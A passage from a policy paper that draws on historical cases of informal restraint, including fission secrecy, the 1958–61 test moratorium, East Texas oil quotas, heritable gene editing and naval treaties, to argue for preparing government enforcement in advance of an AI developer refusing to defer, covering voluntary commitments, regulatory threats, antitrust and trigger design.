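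The informal restraint organized by Breit's committee held. It had advantages that Szilard's scheme had lacked. France was falling to the German army, so few American physicists still needed persuading, and the committee needed the agreement of only one country's journals. War work also soon absorbed most of the people who might have written the papers. A binding rule came with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which gave a new commission legal control over nuclear information (Wellerstein, 2012, *A tale of openness and secrecy*). The act took effect in January 1947, almost eight years after Joliot's refusal.

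### The nuclear test moratorium, 1958–61

By 1958 fallout from nuclear tests had caused alarm around the world, and the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to negotiate a test ban in Geneva. President Eisenhower offered to stop American tests for a year from the start of the talks on 31 October if the other two did the same. All three hurried through final tests in September and October, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003). The Soviet Union then set off two more in the first week of the talks. Eisenhower protested in his *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958). The Soviet tests had released the United States from its pledge, but it continued to refrain from testing.

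France was outside the arrangement and, unlike its three members, did not yet have nuclear weapons. In July 1958, before the moratorium began, it set the first quarter of 1960 as the date for its first test, according to *The Major Decisions That Led to the French Nuclear Tests*. French officials repeated in August 1959 that France was free to go ahead until the Geneva talks produced an agreement, according to The Press' *French Bomb* (1959). France exploded a bomb in the Sahara on 13 February 1960 and three more by the spring of 1961.

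The members had no rule for responding to an outsider's tests, whereas the interwar naval treaties had an escalator clause that let signatories build more ships if a non-signatory did. The members carried on as before. Four days after the first French test, Britain's foreign secretary, Selwyn Lloyd, told Parliament that he preferred to complete the three-power talks and hope that others would join afterwards (Hansard, 1960). France was years behind all three members, so its tests did them little military harm.

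By then the moratorium had no agreed term. On 29 December 1959 Eisenhower announced that it would expire two days later and that the United States considered itself free to resume testing, but would give notice first. The Soviet Union had pledged in August not to test unless the Western powers did, according to the press report *Atom Tests*. For the next twenty months the Americans refrained from testing without having promised to, partly because whoever resumed first would take the blame. American intelligence judged in a secret estimate, the CIA's *Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing* (1961), that early in 1961 Soviet leaders had probably expected the United States to resume first, which would free them to test.

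In May 1961 the Soviet negotiator, Semyon Tsarapkin, threatened that the Soviet Union would resume testing if France or any other Western power tested again, according to The Press's *Test Ban Talks* (1961). France did not test again that summer, but the Soviet Union announced at the end of August that it would resume, and it exploded a bomb on 1 September. In its official statement, the Soviet Union blamed NATO's leading members and singled out the French tests, as Time reported that week.

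The evidence suggests that the French refusal did not cause the moratorium's eventual collapse. In an estimate completed a week after the Soviet announcement, the CIA did not list France among the Soviet motives. It emphasised the needs of Soviet weapons designers, especially for defences against missiles, and the crisis over West Berlin, where Khrushchev wanted to frighten the West into concessions. It dated the decision to late July and noted that preparations at the test site had been under way for many months. The CIA was guessing at an adversary's reasons, so French testing may have had some influence. But a member that wants to leave an agreement for its own reasons can always blame an outsider, and the Soviet Union probably used French testing mainly as an excuse.

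President Kennedy at first ordered only underground and laboratory tests, "with no fallout", on 5 September, and kept open until 9 September an offer to ban tests that produced fallout (Kennedy, 1961, *Statement by the President on Ordering Resumption of Underground Nuclear Tests*). Khrushchev rejected the offer. The United States resumed atmospheric testing in the spring of 1962, and the two countries together tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962. No court or agency could have stopped either country. The only sanctions were bad publicity, which the Soviet Union had evidently decided to accept, and the prospect that the other side would test too.

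The three countries signed a binding agreement, the Limited Test Ban Treaty, on 5 August 1963, 23 months after the Soviet resumption. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground, where they became routine, as Burr and Montford note. France and China refused to sign and tested in the atmosphere for years. The experience of the moratorium had also put Kennedy off informal arrangements. In January 1963 he postponed some tests during negotiations but declared that he had "no intention of again accepting an indefinite moratorium".

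### Oil quotas in East Texas, 1930–35

Prospectors found the enormous East Texas oil field in October 1930, during the Depression. Under the rule of capture, landowners legally owned whatever oil came out of their wells, even if it had drained from under a neighbour's land. A producer that held back therefore lost oil to neighbours who kept pumping. By June 1931 the field was producing over 300,000 barrels a day. The price fell as low as 10 cents a barrel that year, according to the Texas State Library, while the online history *The Oil Wars* puts it at two cents before the state intervened.

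East Texas is best treated as a case of weak law that depended on goodwill. The Texas Railroad Commission, which regulated oil despite its name, set production quotas by legal order, so the limits were never voluntary in the way that the test moratorium was. The commission had first tried to enforce quotas at another field in 1928, under a 1919 law. But in the summer of 1931 a federal court ruled that it could act only against physical waste, and could not limit production to support the price. The legislature had already voted down a bill to give the commission wider powers. According to the Texas State Library, a producer that sued could run its wells wide open for six months to two years while the case went on. During such periods, producers that kept to their quotas did so almost voluntarily.

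Many of those who refused were small independent companies, some of which called the quotas "organized thievery", according to The Texas Observer's *Background of the Oil Majors' Texas Power* (1959). They had some grounds for suspicion, because the governor, Ross Sterling, was a founder of Humble Oil, a large company that stood to gain from higher prices. The quotas also made the owners of the best wells give up the most, because in September 1931 the commission capped every well at 225 barrels a day, regardless of how much land its owner had or how much oil it could produce.

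Sterling had sent in the National Guard in August 1931. The troops were to cut production by 468,000 barrels a day, about two-thirds of the field's output, according to the Ashburton Guardian's *Martial Law* (1931). Once the commission set its September limit of 400,000 barrels for the whole field, the price rose to 85 cents almost overnight. But the higher price made cheating more profitable, and producers went on selling "hot oil", oil produced above the quota, even with soldiers in the field.

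In December 1932, the Supreme Court upheld a ruling against the martial law order. This left the commission in charge of 9,300 wells without armed support and with inspectors who were poorly qualified and easy to intimidate. By then the legislature had passed the Market Demand Act, which let the commission set quotas according to demand. According to the Texas State Library, most producers made sacrifices to keep the system working, but others still sold hot oil or obtained injunctions in federal court, and prices fell again.

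The National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933 let the president ban the transport of hot oil across state lines, so officials could watch shipments as well as wells. The Supreme Court struck down this provision in *Panama Refining v. Ryan* on 7 January 1935, because Congress had given the president no standard for deciding when to use the power. The litigation also revealed that an executive order had accidentally deleted the paragraph that made it an offence under the industry's code to exceed a quota, and that nobody in government had corrected the error for about a year.

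Congress replaced the provision in 46 days with the Connally Hot Oil Act of 1935, which became law on 22 February. The act banned interstate shipments of hot oil directly, without requiring a presidential decision, and several federal courts upheld it. An effective federal rule therefore came three and a half years after the troops arrived, although the last step was quick because Congress already knew what it wanted to prohibit. By 1931, producers had damaged the field by pumping so heavily that the natural pressure pushing oil to the surface had fallen significantly.

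### Heritable gene editing, 2015–21

Heritable gene editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm, so the resulting person can pass the change on to descendants. In December 2015 the American science academies, Britain's Royal Society and the Chinese Academy of Sciences held a summit on it in Washington. The organising committee concluded that clinical use would be irresponsible until scientists had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed that the proposed use was appropriate. Its statement, *On Human Gene Editing* (National Academies, 2015), supported laboratory research but not the use of edited embryos to start a pregnancy. The committee had no power to enforce any of this, and nobody had the job of deciding when its conditions had been met.

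In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. He had tried to disable a gene that HIV uses to enter cells. He presented the work as a way to protect families from HIV, which the girls' father had. The medical case was weak because doctors already had reliable ways to prevent transmission to a child. A Chinese court later found that he and two colleagues had been seeking fame and profit.

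Other scientists did not follow. The organisers of a second summit, meeting in Hong Kong that week, condemned the work as irresponsible, and He's university dismissed him. In 2019 a Russian biologist, Denis Rebrikov, announced plans to implant edited embryos, but Russia's health ministry said this would be premature. He Jiankui had gained no market or lasting scientific advantage and had ruined his reputation. Researchers who held back therefore lost very little, so L in the deferral condition was close to zero.

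Relias Media's *Human germline gene editing holds great promise, dire possibilities* quotes the 2015 committee as pointing out that many countries already banned the practice by law or regulation. The restraint was therefore informal only in some places. China had health ministry rules against it, but no criminal offence that fitted. Prosecutors instead charged He with practising medicine without a licence, and in December 2019, 13 months after the announcement, a court convicted him and sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of three million yuan. An amendment that made it a crime to implant an edited embryo, with a maximum sentence of seven years, took effect in March 2021, 27 months after the announcement.

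Neither could help the three children born from the experiment (the third in 2019), who carry genetic changes with unknown long-term effects. To prevent this, someone would have had to learn of the project and stop it in time. Several scientists abroad knew of He's plans or of the pregnancy, but none of them went public.

### Comparing the cases

| | Fission secrecy | Test moratorium | East Texas quotas | Gene editing |
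|---|---|---|---|---|
| What members deferred | Publishing results on chain reactions | Nuclear tests | Pumping above a quota | Pregnancies from edited embryos |
| Who refused, and why | Joliot's group, which doubted that others would comply and feared losing credit and funding | France, to get its own bomb; then the Soviet Union, for weapons development and pressure over Berlin | Producers, many of them independents, for profit and because they thought the quotas unfair | He Jiankui, to protect families by his own account, for fame and profit according to the court |
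| What the others did | Returned to publishing | Tolerated France; the US resumed after the Soviet Union did | Most complied, while others pumped or sued | Held back and condemned him |
| Enforcement at the time | None | None | Quotas that courts often blocked, and troops | Bans in many countries; weak rules in China |
| Time to a binding rule | Almost 8 years, with voluntary review after 14 months | 23 months from the Soviet resumption | 3½ years from the arrival of troops | 27 months |
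| Lost meanwhile | Possible delay to British and German atomic research | Restraint on over 200 tests | Reservoir pressure and income | Three children's genomes altered |

All four cases are in the table because somebody refused, so they cannot show how often informal restraint fails. A fair sample would include many quiet successes like Breit's committee, which lasted five years. The four cases are more useful for showing how a refusal damages an informal regime.

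The test moratorium gives the best evidence on whose refusal matters, because its members faced both a weak refuser and a strong one. They tolerated four French tests over fourteen months, but the United States ordered new tests within a week of the Soviet announcement. This fits the argument that a refuser must be near the frontier to unravel an agreement. Joliot's refusal fits it too, since only his group and Columbia's were running the decisive experiment in early 1939.

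The cases also suggest different refusals call for different fallbacks. Joliot might have joined if he had believed every laboratory would comply, so a credible sponsor might have been enough. The oil producers were in something closer to a prisoner's dilemma, so the state had to make refusal unprofitable, which it struggled to do until it could block the shipments.

No binding rule arrived until at least 23 months after the refusal, and governments that wanted to act sooner had to improvise. Troops cut production in East Texas within days, but a court later found that Sterling had no authority to impose the order. Chinese prosecutors succeeded with a law on medical licences, but only after the children had been born. In AI, a refuser could overtake its rivals in months, so a law that took two years would probably come too late to keep the others deferring.

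### Where AI development differs

Frontier AI has so few developers that it resembles fission research or the test moratorium more than East Texas. Half a dozen companies can negotiate directly, as they did over the White House accord, and each can notice what the others release. This is less true further from the frontier. Once a developer has published a model's weights, a government faces a situation more like East Texas with its 9,300 wells, because many separate parties can use the model.

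A pause on public model releases is easier to verify than a pause on training. A release is as easy to see as a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere, and American instruments detected the Soviet test of 1 September 1961 before Moscow had admitted to it. Checking that a training run has paused is more like checking for underground tests. In 1958 experts estimated that 170 monitoring posts could detect 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons, but governments could not agree on how to check the doubtful cases. The United States usually asked for 20 inspections a year, later fewer, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than about three. The 1963 treaty banned only the tests that were easy to detect. An AI agreement could likewise end up with firm rules for releases and none for training.

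Of the four cases, oil is the closest match to AI on commercial gain. A producer that kept to its quota lost oil to its neighbours, much as a developer that defers may lose customers to its rivals. But quotas also raised the price of oil, so producers that complied earned more on each barrel they sold. A developer that delays a model gets no comparable reward from its rivals' restraint. It benefits from a lower risk of disaster, but so does a company that refuses to defer. In this respect, voluntary deferral in AI may be harder to sustain than the oil quotas were. The gene-editing case is a poor guide here because He Jiankui's rivals lost nothing by waiting. An AI company would lose sales within weeks if a rival released a much better model.

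The cases also differ in whether a government could force the refuser to comply. Texas producers and He Jiankui were subject to governments that eventually could, as American AI developers are. No government had that power over the Soviet Union or France, and Chinese developers are in much the same position with respect to an American regime.

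## The case for preparing enforcement in advance

After each of the four historical refusals, a binding rule took at least 23 months to arrive. A government could shorten that delay by preparing its powers before any developer refuses. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. Voluntary schemes without sanctions underperform.
2. A credible threat of enforcement makes companies cooperate more.
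3. Rules that a government improvises after a refusal are worse than rules it has prepared.
4. Preparing early costs less than it saves.

If all four premises are true, governments should prepare a fallback now, while most developers are still cooperating. Opponents in Washington have mostly disputed the premise about cost.

### Promises without penalties

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights and sharing information about risks. The White House set no penalties and assigned nobody to check compliance.

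In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the commitments down into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 companies on them. A company earned a point only if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator required. The companies averaged 53.3%, with OpenAI highest at 83.3% and Apple lowest at 13.3%.

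All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which they would want to advertise anyway. They did much worse on promises that brought them no publicity. Eleven scored zero on protecting model weights, and only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government.

A low score does not prove that a company broke a promise. Only one of the eight commitments concerned public reporting, so a company could have kept the others without publishing anything. Companies also have good reason not to describe how they guard their models' weights. Some high scores are too generous. For instance, companies whose models produce no images or audio got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and audio.

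The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading developers, averaged 74.4%, while the other ten companies averaged 40.7%. The developers whose refusal would do the most damage were therefore the ones that could best show they had kept their promises. The scores cannot show how much sanctions would have helped, because no similar group of companies had made the same promises under threat of a penalty.

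Research on the chemical industry does have a comparison group. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the American industry's reputation collapsed. Its trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded with Responsible Care, a programme that required every member to adopt more than 100 management practices. Members set their own targets and assessed their own progress. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the programme, but it had never done so.

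King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with other chemical companies, using emissions records from 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and adjusted for a plant's size and line of business. Companies that polluted more than others in their sector were more likely to be members, and members did not improve any faster than non-members. In some of the statistical models members improved more slowly, but this effect was no longer significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies. The safer reading is that membership made no difference to emissions. Chemical companies were reducing their emissions whether or not they were members, and the industry's toxicity-weighted total fell by nearly half over the period.

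King and Lenox think two things went wrong. Poor performers could join to gain a good reputation, and members could neglect the work because no outsider could notice.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, reached a more negative conclusion using data up to 2001 and correcting for which companies chose to join. They estimated that participation in Responsible Care raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants. However, there is evidence that members' plants had fewer accidents than comparable plants, so the program probably did some good. Part of the reason for the difference may be that outsiders notice an explosion more easily than a slow release.

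The association later changed the programme. Andrew King wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that it had added outside verification and a system for disciplining members, and that these changes seemed to be working. From 2005 every member had to be certified by an independent auditor, but later studies found that this had no significant effect on accidents (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018, *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*) or emissions (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013, *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*). The version of the emissions study published in 2019, which covers 821 plants, reports the same result.

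Part of the explanation may be what the auditors certified. According to Vidovic and colleagues, a company had to show that it had a system for setting and pursuing environmental goals, but it did not have to reach any particular level of emissions. This is a warning for the White House accord, which also relies on outside auditors and has no penalties, although its auditors are at least supposed to check whether a company's controls work.

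The American nuclear industry's inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, has a better reputation. King and Lenox cite research by Joseph Rees, who judged it highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. The institute could pass its findings to the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". It did so twice, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. But nuclear operators were also few and faced little competition. AI has few frontier developers too, but they compete fiercely, so a similar scheme might need a stronger sanction.

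### What a threat adds

Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, modelled how the prospect of legislation affects a voluntary agreement. A regulator offers a polluter an agreement. If the polluter refuses, the legislature may or may not impose a rule. SRCC's *Voluntary Environmental Actions*, a set of teaching notes, gives a textbook version of the polluter's decision, which amounts to accepting the agreement if

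V ≤ q × M

where V is the cost of the agreement, M is the cost of complying with the rule, and q is the probability that the legislature acts. (This q is different from the p used earlier for the chance of stopping a refuser in time.) If regulation would cost the company 100 and has a probability of 0.2, the company will accept a voluntary cost of up to 20. If the probability rises to 0.6, it will accept up to 60, although the rule itself is no stricter.

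A voluntary agreement can achieve more than the rule would, because a company that chooses its own methods can usually cut pollution more cheaply. Suppose the rule would require ten units of reduction at a cost of 10 each, while voluntary reductions cost 5 each. If q, the probability that the rule is imposed when talks fail, is 0.6, the company would accept up to twelve units, but at 0.2 it would accept only four. When q is low, the regulator will also settle for less because it may get nothing if talks fail, so the agreement tends to be weak.

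For an AI developer, M might be the cost of an enforced delay, and q is the developer's own estimate. Promises that a scheme will stay voluntary lower q. The disclaimer in Executive Order 14409 reassures companies that fear a licensing system, but it also gives them less reason to cooperate.

The model has a problem when there are several companies, because some can free-ride. If an agreement among five developers is enough to keep Congress from legislating, a sixth can avoid legislation without joining. Segerson and Miceli found that this makes an agreement less likely. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, were more optimistic. They found that some companies in an industry threatened with an emissions tax would still have reason to join. A partial agreement may be good enough for pollution, since it still makes the air cleaner, but it would be little use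 to AI developers if the company that stayed out was the one the others feared.

The threat in these models is an industry-wide rule, so it punishes the companies that cooperated along with the one that did not. A fallback aimed only at refusers works better. The sixth developer then faces an expected penalty of q × M if it refuses, even if the other five cooperate.

There is less evidence from real companies than there is theory. Boston College's *Evaluating the role of voluntary programs vs. the threat of environmental regulation* summarises research finding that the threat of regulation significantly reduced emissions, while voluntary commitments had little effect. Segerson's *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation* (2018) cites several scholars who think voluntary approaches work best under a strong threat, but adds that threats raise problems that financial incentives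 do not. The closest example in AI is OpenAI's decision to limit its June release in the same month that the government barred foreigners from Anthropic's models. This fits the premise, but it is a single case, and OpenAI may have had its own reasons to want more testing.

Companies can also respond to a threat by doing just enough to make it go away. SRCC describes pre-emptive action, in which companies act voluntarily so that the government will put off a mandatory rule. Once the government puts the rule off, q falls and the companies have less reason to continue. A power already in law is less vulnerable to this because it stays in place after the companies sign an agreement.

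The size of a penalty matters less than whether officials would use it. In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite proposed combining persuasion with sanctions, usually drawn as an enforcement pyramid. A regulator starts at the base with persuasion. If that fails, it moves up to warnings and then fines, and only the most stubborn companies reach the tip, where they lose their licence. In *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, Braithwaite called regulators of this kind "Benign Big Guns", which can be gentle because they have severe penalties available and, crucially, a range of milder ones.

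Smaller penalties matter because developers don't expect a government to use its harshest penalty for a minor breach. Suppose a developer misses an audit deadline. A ban on its model would cost it 100, but officials would impose a ban only 1% of the time, so the expected penalty is 1. If they would impose a fine of 10 half the time, the expected penalty is 5, which makes the fine the stronger deterrent.

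Moving up an enforcement pyramid from warnings to penalties takes time. A regulator that warns a chemical plant in March can fine it in June, but warning an AI developer achieves nothing if the developer publishes its model's weights the following week. Fallback enforcement for AI would need a way to skip the lower levels when the harm is imminent and irreversible.

Threats can also backfire. Braithwaite (2018) argues that punishing particular criminal offenders, or threatening to, provokes defiance more often than it deters, and favours "minimally sufficient deterrence". A developer that now defers partly out of conviction might similarly do no more than the law required once officials began to threaten it. This is a good reason to keep a fallback in the background, but not to keep it secret.

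### Rules made in a hurry

On 21 May 2026, Trump was due to sign the executive order on voluntary testing, and the White House had invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft. It called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already in the air. The legal scholars Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) responded in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that people who wanted less government interference in AI had probably made that interference worse.

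Frazier and Rozenshtein reasoned that officials will seek access to powerful models whether or not a procedure exists. Without one, they get access through back channels, on terms that change from case to case. Then, when somebody releases a model that finds and exploits unknown software flaws at scale, the White House has to respond quickly and under immense political pressure. Frazier and Rozenshtein expect it to overreach. Days before the planned signing, the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and more than 60 allies had already urged the president to make testing mandatory, so there was support for tougher rules even without a crisis.

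Frazier and Rozenshtein were defending a voluntary review, but their argument applies at least as well to a fallback, since a badly drafted power to stop a model can do more damage than a badly drafted invitation to test one. Events soon gave them some support. The government imposed its export order on Anthropic's models on 12 June, 17 days after their article appeared, and by 15 June there were reports that it might change the export order, according to BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026). But Trump had signed a version of the cancelled order ten days before the export order, and having a voluntary procedure on paper did not stop the government from improvising, although the procedure was not ready until August.

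A reasonable objection is that rules written early are likely to set the wrong thresholds, because lawmakers have to guess what a future refusal will look like. The White House commitments of 2023 show how quickly a definition can become outdated. In July they covered models more powerful than any yet released, and listed GPT-4, Claude 2 and the image generator DALL-E 2 as examples of existing models. By September, when eight more companies signed, the White House had changed the definition to models more powerful than the signing company's own best, as Wang and colleagues recount. A law that set the threshold at GPT-4 would now cover many models that nobody regards as dangerous.

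The history of hot oil regulation supports both sides. Congress passed the 1935 law in a hurry and it worked, and Congress wrote it better because it had seen why the courts struck down the 1933 provision. But Congress could learn from that provision only because it had already enacted it.

The problem with thresholds is a much better reason to keep numbers out of a statute than to have no statute. A legislature can decide in advance who may use a power, what they must show, how long an order lasts and how a developer can appeal, because none of this depends on how capable next year's models are. An agency can then set and revise the threshold, but the legislature needs to give it some guidance, which the 1933 provision did not do.

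### What preparation costs

Drafting a law is cheap compared with a crisis. The larger cost of preparation is the risk that a government will misuse the power it has prepared. Preparation is worthwhile if

drafting cost + (chance of misuse × cost of misuse) < chance of refusal × damage avoided

As an invented example, suppose there is a 10% chance of a serious refusal, and a prepared response would prevent 100 units of harm. Preparation then prevents 10 units on average. Suppose also that the effort of drafting the response is equivalent to 1 unit of harm, and that misuse would cause 100. Preparation is worthwhile if the chance of misuse is 5%, since the expected downside is 6 units, but not if the chance is 20%, since the downside is then 21. Two people can therefore agree about the danger of a refusal and still disagree about preparing a fallback, because they estimate the chance of misuse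 differently.

David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, evidently thinks the chance of misuse is high. On the morning of the planned signing, he called Trump and, in one official's words, "derailed it". According to Frazier and Rozenshtein, Sacks reportedly warned that a voluntary review could turn into a de facto licensing regime. The draft already disclaimed such a regime, but Frazier and Rozenshtein concede that a voluntary programme can become a template for a mandatory one.

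The months that followed partly vindicated Sacks. OpenAI narrowed its June release at officials' request, and Adam Thierer later used almost the same phrase as Sacks for the new framework. Yet this happened without any fallback, as officials relied on requests and on older powers that Congress had designed for other purposes. A statute that defined when the government could stop a model and required officials to give reasons might leave less room for informal pressure, but only if it also limited the older powers. Otherwise officials could still use those powers when the new one proved inconvenient.

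Sacks has also accused AI companies of regulatory capture, meaning that an industry shapes rules to suit itself. He was criticizing legislation that Amodei proposed in November, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The chemical industry shows that such suspicions can be justified. The Cato Institute's *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* describes how the Chemical Manufacturers Association used environmentalism to discourage rules that would have raised its members' costs, while DuPont used it to encourage rules that raised its rivals' costs. A leading AI developer could similarly help write standards that it already meets, then press the government to act against a cheaper competitor that does not.

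The danger is greatest if companies help decide who gets punished. King and Lenox suggested leaving sanctions to "informed outsiders" so that members could not use the sanctions for their own strategic ends. That prevents the most direct form of capture, but outsiders who know enough about frontier AI to fill this role have often worked for one of the companies or hope to.

Trump attributed the cancellation to competition with China, telling reporters that the United States was ahead and that he did not want to do "anything that's going to get in the way of that lead". Even an unused fallback can cause delay, because a threat that works makes companies defer more, and developers beyond its reach gain whatever time the others lose. Frazier and Rozenshtein accept that the 90-day review window they discuss would be a real drawback in a fast race, and that someone could sincerely think it outweighed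 the benefit to security. They also quote Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who observed that six models had come out in one three-month period. At that rate, government testers might become a bottleneck.

The 30-day limit in the order Trump finally signed is not enough for supporters to answer the China objection. The objection is strongest against long pauses, which also most need a fallback.

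Penalties may also discourage developers from joining in the first place. Suppose membership of a scheme is worth 5 to a developer and compliance costs 3, leaving a gain of 2. If there is a 5% chance that officials will wrongly fine an honest member, the developer will join only if the fine is 40 or less. Suppose also that a member could gain 9 by secretly breaking the rules, but would then face a 50% chance of the fine. Cheating raises the chance of a fine by 45 percentage points, so the fine must be at least 20 to deter it. Any fine between 20 and 40 therefore deters cheating without discouraging honest developers from joining. But if the chance of a wrongful fine rises to 10%, no fine can do both, because honest developers will accept at most 20 and deterring cheats takes at least 22.5. The government then needs better evidence about who is cheating, since a larger fine would drive honest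 members away.

BBB National Programs, which promotes independent self-regulation, points out that under existing law the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that make deceptive claims about their AI. A developer that publicly promises safeguards and does not provide them could therefore risk enforcement, while one that promises nothing avoids that risk. A fallback could correct this by applying the same penalty to developers outside the scheme, so that they could not avoid it by staying out.

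A weak rule might make AI less safe than no rule. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) modelled a general-purpose developer and a specialist, such as a company that adapts the developer's model for hospitals. The developer first decides how much to invest in performance and safety. The specialist then adds to both and sells the product, and the two share the revenue. A regulator can set a minimum level of safety for either or both.

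Suppose, using illustrative numbers, that without regulation the developer brings safety to 4 and the specialist raises it to 6. The developer doesn't stop below 4, because the specialist would then stop below 6 and the product would earn less. Now the regulator requires the specialist to reach 5. The developer can cut its investment to 2, knowing that the specialist has to make up the difference, and the product goes on sale at 5. Laufer and colleagues proved that some weak minimum lowers safety in this way across a broad class of cases. They also found that this never happens when the minimum applies only to the general-purpose developer. Suitable minimums for both companies can leave both better off, because neither has to worry that the other will leave it to do all the work.

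This counts against regulating only the hospitals and law firms that use AI, but it hardly weakens the case for a fallback aimed at frontier developers. The model includes only one general-purpose developer, so it doesn't cover a race between several.

### The antitrust problem

Antitrust law makes it risky for developers to enforce an agreement themselves without a government fallback, perhaps by denying shared research to a company that refuses to cooperate. The law prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrain trade, and a pact to delay products, or to punish a company that will not delay, can look like such an agreement. King and Lenox cite antitrust rules as one reason the chemical association had so little control over its members. In the Tuck article, King notes that effective programmes get their discipline from campaigning organisations or the threat of government regulation.

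AI companies have already run into the problem. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, and Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

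Publicly supporting a slowdown is different from agreeing on one with a competitor, as the companies will presumably argue, but conditional cooperation blurs the difference. A developer that announces it will pause if its rivals do has made something close to an offer, and a rival that then pauses may appear to have accepted it. The statements that would most reassure other developers could therefore also help a plaintiff argue that the companies had an agreement.

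For *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts about a waiver. Most of those who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The obvious risk of an exemption is that companies allowed to discuss when to release their models could easily go on to discuss prices. Guidance carries less of that risk, but it would not stop private plaintiffs like the subscribers from suing.

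A fallback avoids part of the difficulty, because a developer that delays a model under a government order does not need an agreement with anyone. Informal encouragement from officials gives much less protection. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940), which concerned oil companies' efforts to prop up petrol prices in the 1930s, the Supreme Court held that tacit approval from government employees would not have made the scheme lawful. Developers that agree on common standards among themselves while the White House observes therefore probably face more legal risk than if an agency imposed the same standards. They would also be safer reporting a suspected refuser to that agency and letting it choose the penalty.

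## Triggers and who may pull them

A fallback needs a trigger, a defined event or finding that allows a government to use the fallback. If the trigger is too sensitive, officials can stop a developer that has done nothing wrong. If it is too hard to meet or too slow, a developer that refuses to coordinate may finish its work before anyone can act.

A complete trigger has six parts. Suppose, as an invented example, that a law lets the secretary of commerce hold up a model if its developer will not have it tested. The law would need to settle:

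- the observable event: the developer turns down a written request from CAISI, the government's testing unit;
- the threshold: the rule covers only models trained with more than a stated amount of compute;
- the decider: the secretary of commerce;
- the time allowed: the secretary must act within ten days of the refusal;
- the authorised action: the secretary may suspend the model's release for up to 30 days;
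- the way back: the suspension ends as soon as CAISI has tested the model.

Leaving out one part can invalidate the whole power. The Supreme Court struck down the 1933 hot-oil provision because it lacked a standard for when to act, which is roughly what a threshold provides.

A trigger is automatic if the action follows from the event without anyone deciding to take it, and discretionary if an official has to decide whether to act. Developers can rely more on an automatic trigger because it doesn't depend on an official being willing to act against a popular company. In the deferral condition, this raises p, a member's estimate of the chance that someone will stop a refuser in time. But an automatic rule also applies when the result is absurd, such as when a developer misses a testing deadline because its offices have flooded.

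Triggers also differ in whether they depend on a refusal or a danger. The invented law above depends on a refusal, while the emergency order in the FRONTIER Act depends on an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials can prove that a developer turned down a written request, but the developer's model may be harmless. A danger-based trigger addresses what people fear, and it also covers a cooperative developer with a dangerous model. However, the best evidence of danger usually comes from testing the model, which a developer that refuses to cooperate doesn't allow.

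### The naval escalator clause

Britain, France and the United States signed the London Naval Treaty in March 1936, two months after Japan withdrew from the negotiations. They agreed to build no battleship over 35,000 tons and to mount no gun with a bore over 14 inches. Because Japan might not accept these limits, they included two triggers in the treaty. NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* reproduces their wording.

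Under Article 4, if any power that had signed the Washington treaty of 1922 failed to accept the 14-inch limit by 1 April 1937, the limit would automatically rise to 16 inches. The US secretary of state, Cordell Hull, reported in *The Secretary of State to the Minister in Switzerland (Wilson)* (1937) that Japan objected to restricting the type of ship without restricting the number. Japan formally declined on 27 March, according to Hansard (1937), and the limit rose.

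The rise came too late for Britain, which had to order the guns for its 1937 battleships by late 1936. Japan would not reveal its intentions that early, according to the naval history site Navy General Board. All five ships of the King George V class therefore got 14-inch guns, while the Americans, on a slightly different schedule, could still switch to 16-inch ones. An automatic trigger is of little use to members that must commit before it takes effect.

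Under Article 25, if a non-member authorised, built or acquired a ship beyond the limits, any member could exceed those limits as far as it thought its security required. That member first had to tell the others exactly what it planned and why, and then consult them for three months.

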